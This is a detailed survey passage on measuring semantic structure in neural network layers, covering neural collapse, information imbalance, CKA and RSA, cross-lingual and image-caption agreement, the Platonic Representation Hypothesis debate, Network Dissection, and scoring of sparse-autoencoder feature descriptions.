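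Plotting a point cloud in two dimensions adds errors. If eight tight groups sit at the corners of a cube, a flat projection along one edge shows only four. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP bend the cloud to keep close neighbours together, but they can split an even cloud into separate clumps. The distances between clumps are also unreliable, since at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart. Doimo's plots of density peaks are safer because he finds the peaks in the full space and uses two dimensions only to draw them.

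### Structure that fades during training

Clusters can become tighter while the distances between them stop reflecting how similar their contents are. In a classifier trained until it makes almost no errors on its training data, the last layer tends towards a state called neural collapse. All inputs with the same label end up at the same point, and if the labels are equally common, the points for different labels are equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs. With *K* labels, the cosine of the angle between any two of these points is −1/(*K* − 1).

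In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) asked how language models can learn relations between meanings if training pushes them towards this state. Long passages of text almost never occur twice, so nearly every passage has exactly one correct next word. The researchers trained small transformers on three artificial languages with the same property. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs consisted of a unique number, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word such as "small circle". The network had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle" or "red square". Under the training objective, these two labels are as different as any other two.

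At regular intervals during training, the researchers computed how similar the last layer's representations were for every pair of inputs. They compared these similarities with the number of attributes the inputs shared (colour, shape, both or neither) and with whether the inputs had the same label. Around the thirtieth pass through the data, the representations followed the shared attributes, in some networks almost perfectly. For example, red circles were closer to red squares than to blue squares. Over 10,000 passes, this pattern weakened and the representations moved towards neural collapse. Both the early pattern and the later move towards collapse were strongest in the largest networks.

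A second language had a sentence-like template and categories of unequal frequency, and a third had nested phrases. Both showed the same rise and fall. In the nested language, narrow networks with 8 or 16 coordinates kept more of the semantic arrangement than wider ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a narrow network cannot move as easily to an arrangement that separates every label.

A score that rewards tight, well-separated clusters would therefore be highest at the end of training, when the distances between clusters are least informative about what the inputs share. The family tree at the output of ResNet152 does not contradict this, because that network had not reached collapse. Its peaks matched the 300 categories with an ARI of only about 0.55, whereas full collapse would put each category at a single point and give an ARI of 1.

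The experiment's results may not apply to large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once or a few times and may never reach the later phase. The fading also varied across the layers of the small transformers. Organisation by exact label was generally strongest near the output, while the shared attributes could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

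## Agreement between representations of the same content

In the four-sentence example, the Italian translations can distinguish the meaning layer from the form layer, while clusters and density peaks can't. Translation replaces the words and keeps the meaning, so a layer that arranges English sentences by meaning should arrange their translations the same way. A layer that arranges sentences by noun length need not, because translation can change the length of the nouns. Photographs and their captions are a stricter test because they share content but hardly any surface features.

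The usual scores compare relations between sentences within each language and ignore the distance from a sentence to its translation. They would not change if a layer moved every Italian sentence by the same large amount in one direction, because the Italian sentences would keep the same neighbours among themselves.

### Information imbalance, CKA and RSA

*Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced information imbalance, which uses only the order of neighbours. To compute it from representation *X* (say, of English sentences) to representation *Y* (of their translations):

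1. Find the nearest neighbour of each item in *X*.
2. In *Y*, rank all the other items by their distance from the same item, and note the rank of the neighbour found in step 1.
3. Average these ranks over all *N* items and multiply by 2 / (*N* − 1).

The result is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in *X* are also near neighbours in *Y*, and close to 1 if they are no closer in *Y* than random items. With 1,000 items, a value of 0.10 means that an item's nearest neighbour in *X* is, on average, about its 50th nearest in *Y*.

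In the meaning layer, the ox and the elephant are each other's nearest neighbours in both languages, and so are the car and the motorcycle, so all four ranks are 1. In the form layer, the ox and the car are nearest neighbours in English but have rank 3, the worst possible, in Italian. The elephant and the motorcycle are also nearest neighbours in English but have rank 2 in Italian. The form layer's average rank is therefore 2.5, which is worse than the average of 2 expected from random neighbours.

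Published versions rescale the average rank differently. *Do Machine-Learning Atomic Descriptors and Order Parameters Tell the Same Story?* (2022) multiplies it by 2/*N*, and *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance* also gives the nearest neighbour rank 0 instead of 1. With four sentences, the choice matters a great deal:

| Version | Meaning layer | Chance | Form layer |
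|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / (*N* − 1), ranks from 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 / *N*, ranks from 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 / *N*, ranks from 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With 1,000 items, the three versions differ by at most about 0.003.

Unlike most agreement scores, information imbalance has a direction. If *y* = *x*², two points with similar *x* also have similar *y*, but two points with similar *y* may have *x* values of opposite sign. The imbalance is therefore lower from *x* to *y* than from *y* to *x*.

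Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of similarities as well as their order. In its linear form, the researcher subtracts the average representation and computes the inner product of every pair of inputs, which is large when both points lie far from the centre in the same direction. This gives one table of similarities, *K*, for the first representation and another, *L*, for the second. The score is

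CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this measure is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. Its value ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same when either point cloud is rotated or scaled uniformly.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The researcher lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation and correlates the two lists, here with a Spearman correlation. *Representational geometry* points out that RSA is convenient because nobody has to work out which brain cell corresponds to which unit of a model.

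All these scores differ between the two layers in the example. The last column gives the average over all possible pairings of the sentences, matched or mismatched.

| Score, English against Italian | Meaning layer | Form layer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average neighbour rank (lower is better) | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| RSA | 1 | −0.49 | 0 |

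### Translations in DeepSeek-V3

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* is the most detailed use of information imbalance to find semantic layers. Acevedo and colleagues ran sentence pairs from novels through DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model, using 1,000 to 3,000 pairs for each of six languages paired with English. They left out the last two tokens of every sentence because these were nearly always punctuation and would have made the representations trivially alike.

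Agreement between English and Italian was best in the central layers, worse at the output and worst at the input. Results for Spanish, Dutch, German and French were nearly the same. Hungarian, the only one of the six languages outside the Indo-European family, showed the same pattern across layers, but with weaker agreement throughout. In smaller Llama 3 models, agreement was also best in the inner layers, and it improved with model size.

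The pooling rule strongly affected agreement. The highest neighbourhood overlap was about 0.4 when the vectors of the last 20 tokens were averaged, 0.2 when they were joined end to end, and 0.1 when only the last token was used. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a sentence is spread over many tokens. They suggest that averaging helps because it removes information about word order, which differs between a sentence and its translation.

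In the central layers, representations of English text predicted those of the other languages as well as the reverse. English was the better predictor in the later layers, but it was slightly worse in the first layers, possibly because of how the model splits words into tokens. When DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters processed the same English text, they predicted each other about equally well up to the middle layers, but DeepSeek-V3 was a much better predictor after that. A symmetric score such as CKA would not have shown these differences between directions.

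As a control, Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the Spanish sentences so that they no longer matched the English ones. The information imbalance then stayed close to 1 at every layer, so central layers do not score well regardless of which sentences they receive.

### Images and captions

For images, the researchers first compared 1,000 pairs of photographs from the same ImageNet category, such as two different accordions. In Image GPT, the information imbalance reached its minimum of about 0.65 at 42% of the network's depth, then rose to about 0.85 at the output. In DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, the imbalance fell steadily to about 0.35 at the last layer. This fits how the two models were trained, since Image GPT has to produce pixels at its output, while DINOv2's last layer is meant for use in other tasks.

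The Image GPT result is encouraging because 42% of the way through the model's 48 blocks is about block 20, where Doimo found the dip in intrinsic dimension and where categories were easiest to read. But this first comparison used ImageNet labels to pair the photographs, so it isn't label-free.

The second comparison used photographs from a collection called Flickr30k, each with five captions written by people. Acevedo and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3 fixed at about 60% of its depth and compared it with every layer of the image models. The best layers were the same as before:

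| Language and image representation | Language to image | Image to language |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 (last layer) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Image GPT (about 40% depth) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For CLIP's image and text networks, the lowest value was about 0.25, where lower values mean closer agreement. DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 therefore agreed better than CLIP's two networks, which were trained to agree, even though neither model was trained on the other's kind of data. Part of the gap came from CLIP's limit of 77 tokens per text, but on captions short enough to fit, CLIP still scored 0.18, compared with 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2.

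*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between all pairs of layers in newer models, using neighbourhood overlap on images and captions from Wikipedia. Overlap peaked at 0.143 between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the highest overlap. This differs from the DINOv2 result, though the two studies also used different captions, scores and pooling rules for images. Both support the view that agreement is specific to particular layers, but the exact layer seems to depend on these choices.

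### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which would explain why a model of text and a model of images might agree. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are images and sentences, and larger networks trained on more varied tasks supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

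Their mathematical argument starts from an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one sentence, and each image or sentence belongs to exactly one event. Some contrastive networks learn representations *f* whose inner products satisfy

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together in time. Because images and sentences correspond one to one with events, these probabilities are the same for both. An image network and a text network would therefore end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant, and so with the same arrangement of events.

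Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words can't fully convey, and a belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to photograph. They expect agreement to rise only as far as the shared information allows.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that image and language models are converging on similar representations. Its main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, for which it measured the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours. Better language models had higher overlap with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16, where identical neighbourhoods would score 1 and chance is about 0.01. The paper left open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

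*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align, but it disputes the philosophical claim that they converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution isn't itself a representation. A researcher looking for a semantic layer can leave this dispute aside, because the method only requires that some layers agree more than others.

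### How much agreement survives calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger models can score higher without their representations agreeing more. First, the CKA score expected by chance rises with the ratio of coordinates to inputs, which reached 8 in the original comparison. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest score is more likely to be large by chance.

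To correct both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. If *s* is the real score and τ is the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbourhood overlap, it stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of neighbours, not the width of the layer. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They consider this a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

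Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree on them by agreeing on broad categories. In a larger collection, an image model might pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million image-caption pairs, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models for the same kind of data still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. When they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the agreement between images and text was stable.

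Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. More detailed captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

Several replies appeared later in 2026:

- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the collapse at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. This is true, but it doesn't explain why models of the same kind of data pass the finer test.
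- *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that noisy captions weaken the measured agreement, just as measurement errors weaken a correlation. Correcting for this noise changed which models agreed best.
- Herbst and colleagues found that the trend depends on the captions. On a collection with long, careful descriptions, the correlation between a language model's score on a knowledge test and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.66. It was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 on short synthetic ones. Shortening the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length only lowered it to 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

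You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute that the surviving agreement is only local. They connected each model's points with a minimum spanning tree and counted the links two trees shared. This overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, both the agreement and its growth with model size weakened.

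Their result on distances supports Gröger and colleagues, but the minimum spanning tree is a questionable test of global structure. It always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. That may be why tree overlap and neighbourhood overlap had a correlation of 0.968 across the model pairs.

These studies make it credible that representations of images and text agree broadly, but doubtful that they agree in fine detail. Comparing a layer with captions may therefore show that it separates dogs from cars, but not that it arranges dog breeds sensibly. Translations preserve far more detail than captions, so they should allow a finer test.

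The two errors that Gröger and colleagues found are less serious in comparisons of layers within one network. If all layers have the same width and the researcher plots every layer, neither width nor the search for a maximum can favour one of them. CKA's chance score can still change with depth, because it also depends on how evenly a layer's variance is spread over its directions. Plotting the score for shuffled pairs next to the real score shows this change.

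### What pairs share besides meaning

The pairs depend on the judgement of translators and caption writers, which is a form of supervision. However, a translation or caption pair contains much less human judgement than a category label. The pairs don't specify that an ox resembles an elephant more than a car, so the method has to find that relation independently in each language. This argument doesn't apply to photographs paired by category. In a new scientific field, there may also be no second description of the data.

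A more serious problem is that translations share more than meaning. A long sentence usually has a long translation, and names, numbers and question marks often carry over unchanged. If a layer recorded only sentence length, sentences of similar length would be neighbours in English and their translations would be neighbours in Italian, and this agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the layer encodes meaning.

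Shuffling the pairs can't show whether the representations agree because of meaning, since a sentence and its translation have similar lengths as well as a shared meaning, and shuffling removes both. An information imbalance of 1 after shuffling shows that the pairs had something in common, but not what. In a collection drawn from novels, for example, two sentences might be neighbours in both languages because they mention the same character.

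There is some evidence that agreement between translations doesn't come simply from shared names, punctuation or sentence length. Names and punctuation are already present in the input, yet agreement in DeepSeek-V3 was weakest in the first layers. Acevedo and colleagues also restricted the sentences to 40 to 80 tokens, which limits differences in length without removing them. Comparing photographs with their captions is safer in this respect because a photograph has no sentence length or punctuation, although the two may still share little more than a broad topic.

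A better control varies form and meaning separately. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares each sentence with a paraphrase and with a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same grammatical structure. Its symmetric similarity measure is 1 minus the average of the information imbalance in the two directions. A layer is a much better candidate for semantic structure if its representations of the sentences agree with those of the paraphrases but not the syntax twins than if they agree with both. The paraphrases should also differ in length from the originals and share as few words with them as possible.

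### When a few directions decide the score

CKA is particularly vulnerable to shared features of this kind because, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows, a direction's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has nine other directions, with a variance of 1, that are unrelated to the other layer's. With enough inputs, their CKA is 100² / (100² + 9), or about 0.999, even though they share only one of their ten directions.

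In models with massive activations, the direction of greatest variance among averaged token vectors may mostly reflect text length, which translations share. CKA could then easily show almost perfect agreement between two languages because of length alone. Neighbour ranks are less sensitive to a single direction, but this one can still influence them because it affects the distances between texts.

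In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and used CKA to compare the result with the original layer. The CKA difference exceeded that between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points only after they had removed 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a film review was positive had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

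The same insensitivity affects comparisons between images and text. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, Koepke and colleagues found that CKA between an image model and a language model was 83% to 92% of its value between two image models. For RSA, the figure was only 51% to 58%. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, and RSA was highest when they kept only those three. Models of the same kind of data agreed on the smaller directions, so those directions were not noise.

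CKA can also overstate similarity when representations are very wide. Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of 20 tokens, which gave each sentence more than 143,000 coordinates. CKA then indicated strong agreement between English and Italian in the first layers, while information imbalance and neighbourhood overlap indicated almost none. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reproduces this kind of error with tables of random numbers and recommends a debiased version of CKA, which correctly found no similarity. Debiasing removes the effect of width, but the directions with the most variance still dominate the score.

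CKA is still useful for finding corresponding layers in two networks, even though a high value is weak evidence that the layers encode the same details. Ding and colleagues found that it could match layer 7 of one BERT model with layer 7 of another and distinguish that layer from layers 4 and 10. A score based on canonical correlations couldn't, because differences in random initialization affected it more than differences in depth.

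### Agreement through shared data or bias

Two models can also agree because they learned the same biases from similar data. In the translation experiments, one network processes both languages, so any bias it has affects both sides of the comparison. Training data seem to affect agreement. Across 11 languages in the model Qwen3-8B, those with more content on the web agreed better with English, with a correlation of −0.86 between web presence and the lowest information imbalance. Adding Chinese weakens the correlation to −0.56, though Acevedo and colleagues think their source underestimates its web presence. A layer might therefore score badly on a language that is rare on the web because the model learned that language poorly, even if the layer organises English by meaning.

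Agreement between separately trained models is useful evidence only if the models differ in ways that shape their representations. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective affects how stable the similarity between image models is from one dataset to another, while architecture and size matter less. Comparing two models with the same objective therefore provides little independent evidence, even if one is a transformer and the other isn't. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could make representations converge for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

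Their best reply is that models such as DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 agree even though they differ in both objective and type of data. Koepke and colleagues answer that overlapping internet data should still produce broad agreement, because people photograph and write about many of the same things. An image model that responds mainly to the water around ships could therefore agree well with a language model, because "ship" often appears near "sea" in text.

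## Alignment with human-defined concepts

An image model that groups photographs of ships may be responding to the ships or to the water. To find out which, a researcher can run it on photographs in which people have outlined ships and water separately, then check which outlined areas the activations match more closely.

The case for such comparisons is that what counts as meaningful depends on how people understand the data. In the four-sentence example, noun length is as real a property of the sentences as topic, but topic counts as meaning because people understand sentences by their topic. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines a layer's interpretability as its alignment with concepts that people recognise.

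The researcher's own inputs can stay unlabelled, because the human reference comes from outside them. It can take several forms:

- A concept dataset, in which people have marked objects, materials, colours and so on. The researcher uses it to learn what parts of the network respond to, and assumes that they respond to the same things in the unlabelled inputs.
- A word hierarchy such as WordNet, the dictionary database behind ImageNet. An ox and an elephant are both mammals, while an ox and a car share only much broader categories, so a layer should place the ox nearer the elephant.
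- Similarity judgements, in which people decide which of several things are most alike.
- A language model that describes in words what activates part of a network, using concepts it learned from human text.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. They tested convolutional networks, in which each unit (one channel of a layer) produces an activation map, a grid with one activation for each region of the image. The method treats each unit as follows:

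1. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, across all positions in all images.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
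4. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

The layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the example of a neuron that activates only on pictures of pets, here two dogs and a cat, to show why IoU is a sensible choice. A score that measured only the share of activating pictures that show the concept would accept "animal", which is too broad, because every activating picture shows an animal. A score that measured only the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron would accept "dog", which is too narrow, because every dog picture activates it. Of the three concepts, only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

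The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, however. If a unit's marked area and a concept's labelled area are equally large, they need to share only 8% of that area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

In AlexNet, the first two layers mostly had detectors for colours and textures, and the fifth had more for objects and their parts. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the method's labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. In the same two layers, they accepted 82% and 91% of the labels written by other people.

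Part of the gap in the first layer comes from the concept list, which lacks many of the simple patterns that early units detect. Broden has 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours, so a layer of object detectors can match many more concepts than a layer of colour detectors. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly. They expected later versions to include more concepts, but even a longer list would be limited to concepts that people have thought of.

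A unit may also match something that merely accompanies the concept. The method labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where a person had written "windows". Pixel labels can separate a ship from the water beside it, but they help less with a crosswalk, because it consists of lines. To tell whether the unit detects crosswalks or lines, a researcher would need images that contain one without the other, such as horizontal lines on a window blind.

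### Rotating the axes

Network Dissection examines one unit at a time, which makes sense only if single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. If concepts lie along most directions in a layer, any mixture should match concepts about as well as a single unit.

Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer. Suppose one unit detects lamps and another detects dogs. After a 45-degree rotation, one new unit responds to lamps plus dogs and the other to lamps minus dogs, so neither matches a single concept well. In the experiment, the number of concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The later layers could undo any of these rotations exactly, so the network could still classify images just as well.

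The result is good evidence that training had aligned some concepts with individual units. But a rotation preserves every distance between points, so it also preserves the point cloud's intrinsic dimension, effective rank, density peaks and nearest neighbours. A layer can therefore lose most of its detectors while the same inputs stay near each other. This makes a low detector count weak evidence that the layer lacks semantic structure, although a high count does show that single units match human concepts.

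Bau and colleagues found many texture detectors but few object detectors in self-supervised networks. They concluded that self-supervision is much weaker than labels at producing interpretable concepts, but some object concepts may also lie along directions that match no single unit. The number of concepts with detectors also depends on the layer's width. When they tripled the number of units in AlexNet's fifth layer, many more concepts had detectors, although accuracy was slightly lower.

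### Predicting clusters from concepts

In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi avoid the dependence on units. Their reverse probe takes a list of the concepts present in an image and predicts which k-means cluster the image's representation falls into, which is the opposite direction from a linear probe. The score is the mutual information between clusters and concepts, *H*(cluster) − *H*(cluster | concepts).

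The reverse probe's error on an image is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct cluster. Its average error on new images is an upper bound on the second term, so subtracting this average from the first term gives a cautious estimate of the score.

The two kinds of probe can disagree. Suppose a layer places red squares at the top left, blue squares at the bottom left, blue circles at the top right and red circles at the bottom right. No straight line separates red from blue, so the layer has no single direction for "red" and an ordinary probe for colour does badly. The reverse probe succeeds because an item's colour and shape together determine its cluster.

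Laina and colleagues used classifiers trained on other datasets to label ImageNet photographs for scenes, materials, textures and more, which gave them a broad list of concepts without paying people to label every image. In one self-supervised network, two clusters both contained French horns. ImageNet's labels could not explain the difference, but labels for people and hands did, because some photographs showed someone playing the instrument. The broader list partly addresses the problem of missing concepts, and the example shows how easily a short list can make a meaningful cluster look arbitrary.

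Reverse-probe scores mostly rose with the accuracy of ordinary probes, but the rankings differed. For example, DINO had a higher probe accuracy than OBoW, another self-supervised method, on the same architecture (75.3% against 73.8%), but a lower normalised mutual information (68.7 against 71.5). Methods that use clusters during training tended to score well, perhaps partly because the score uses k-means. Mutual information also rises with the number of clusters, so researchers have to keep that number fixed when comparing layers.

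### Describing features with language models

Many units respond to several unrelated things, and no fixed list covers everything a language model might represent. The usual response to the first problem is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. It approximates each hidden representation as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *d*ᵢ is a learned direction and *f*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, which is zero for most features on any given token. The layers of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 coordinates, and one autoencoder for this model has about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active at a time. Because the autoencoder learns its own directions, rotating the layer should not matter much.

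Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replace the fixed list with free description. They run the network on 10 million tokens of text and collect passages that activate a feature. A language model sees 40 of these passages, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. Another model then uses the description in one of several tests:

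- Simulation: predict the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: decide which whole passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.
- Intervention: after someone artificially changes the feature's activation, judge whether the description fits the change in the text that the network writes.

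Fuzzing scores correlated best with people's ratings of the descriptions (Spearman correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The intervention test picked up features that the other tests missed, such as one that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it.

These scores are of limited use for choosing a layer. Paulo and colleagues found that they were lower in the earliest layers but stayed about the same from there to the output. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) may offer a better way to compare layers. It describes features in a structured language instead of free prose. These descriptions are as accurate as ordinary ones and more consistent, and their structure lets researchers measure how complex a layer's features are.

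#### The strongest activations

A description based on the passages that activate a feature most can fit those passages precisely but be wrong about the rest. Paulo and colleagues found that such descriptions rarely matched inactive passages but often missed passages with weaker activations. Scoring the descriptions only on the strongest activations would hide this problem. Network Dissection has a similar limitation because its threshold discards the weakest 99.5% of each unit's activations.

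Paulo and colleagues recommend showing the language model passages from the whole range of activations. This helps, but some of the resulting descriptions are too broad to be useful. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) still instructs a judging model to treat the text with the highest activation as the primary evidence. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a feature looks coherent on its top examples but stops activating when the same content is paraphrased. This is particularly serious for a claim that the feature encodes meaning.

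Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, treat each description of a feature as a hypothesis. An AI agent proposes several competing descriptions and writes prompts to test them against each other. In their experiments, this produced better descriptions than a single attempt did. Writing new prompts is also the most direct way to separate a concept from its correlates, because the agent can, for example, write about ships without mentioning water.

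#### How reliable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring with different text collections, different random samples of passages, different models writing the descriptions, and reworded descriptions. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. When only the sample of passages changed, the ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores overlapped no more reliably than chance. Average scores were fairly stable, so an average over many features is safer evidence about a layer than a few impressive examples.

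Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even rewording the description, although Paulo and colleagues had found it closest to human ratings.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another problem with fuzzing in 1,001 scoring runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Because of how the software built the test, passages with wrongly marked tokens had 3.6 marks on average, and correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule that counted marks and never read the description was right 96.9% of the time, provided it knew how many marks the wrong passages had. The language models that did read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. (Both figures give equal weight to the two kinds of passage.)

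This does not mean the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the difference, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while that of the one original scoring model he could rerun barely changed. In a separate simulation test on newly cut text, another model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the correct description and 0.013 when it read a different feature's description, so the descriptions do contain information about the features. Chen's results cast doubt on how high the published scores are, but he found no evidence that the published rankings are wrong.

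Detection on the same passages is probably the best of these tests for comparing layers. The passages have no marks to count, and using the same ones for every layer removes one large source of variation. A researcher should also report the score for shuffled descriptions, especially since earlier work cited by Chen found that autoencoders on untrained networks score close to those on trained ones.

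### Human similarity judgements

Comparing a network's representations with human similarity judgements requires no list of concepts or description. In the odd-one-out task, people see three images and choose the one least like the others. The network's answer is the image left after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time.

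Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected such judgements on three kinds of image triplet: images of broadly different things, images from within one category, and two images from one category with one from another. On the last kind, standard classifiers agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. On images of broadly different things, a Vision Transformer classifier agreed with people only 36% of the time and DINOv2 57%, while people agreed with each other 62% of the time.

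A representation can separate categories well and still arrange them in a way that people would not recognise. In the Vision Transformer, for example, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Doimo and colleagues found a sensible hierarchy of categories, but they used a different network, ResNet152, and built the hierarchy from the density between groups, not from the similarity of individual images.

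The layer that best matches human perception also varies between networks. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found the closest match in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in a middle layer of Vision Transformers trained on images with text. A rule of thumb about depth that works for one kind of network may therefore fail for another.

#### Comparing a model with its own answers

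Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, gave eight language models two tasks from psychology. In one, the model repeatedly chose the two words most closely related to each of 5,000 nouns from a set of 16. In the other, it freely named five words associated with each noun. The researchers treated nouns with similar patterns of answers as similar in meaning, then used RSA to compare these similarities with those in the model's hidden layers.

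The average correlation was 0.43 for the forced choices and 0.18 for free association. Free answers spread over such a large vocabulary that two related nouns often had few answers in common. Similarities averaged over the hidden layers of the other seven models had a much higher correlation, 0.74.

The study shows that a model's answers reflect part of its internal arrangement of words, but not that people would arrange the words the same way. Testing this still requires human judgements. The low correlations Shani and colleagues found with typicality ratings suggest that the match could be poor in places.

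The best layer again depended on how the researchers obtained each word's vector. With a prompt that focused on the word, such as a question about its meaning, agreement with the forced choices peaked about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged the word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, agreement peaked at about 72%.

#### Training networks to agree with people

Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained networks to match human judgements. They fitted a linear transformation to one large image model so that its similarities matched those judgements, then used this model to generate artificial judgements for ImageNet photographs. Further training on these moved other image models' representations of lizards closer to those of other animals. On the broadest comparisons, the retrained models matched the majority human choice 66% to 69% of the time, more often than individual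 people agreed with each other.

The new representations also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection when each category had a single labelled example. They raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they mislead image models.

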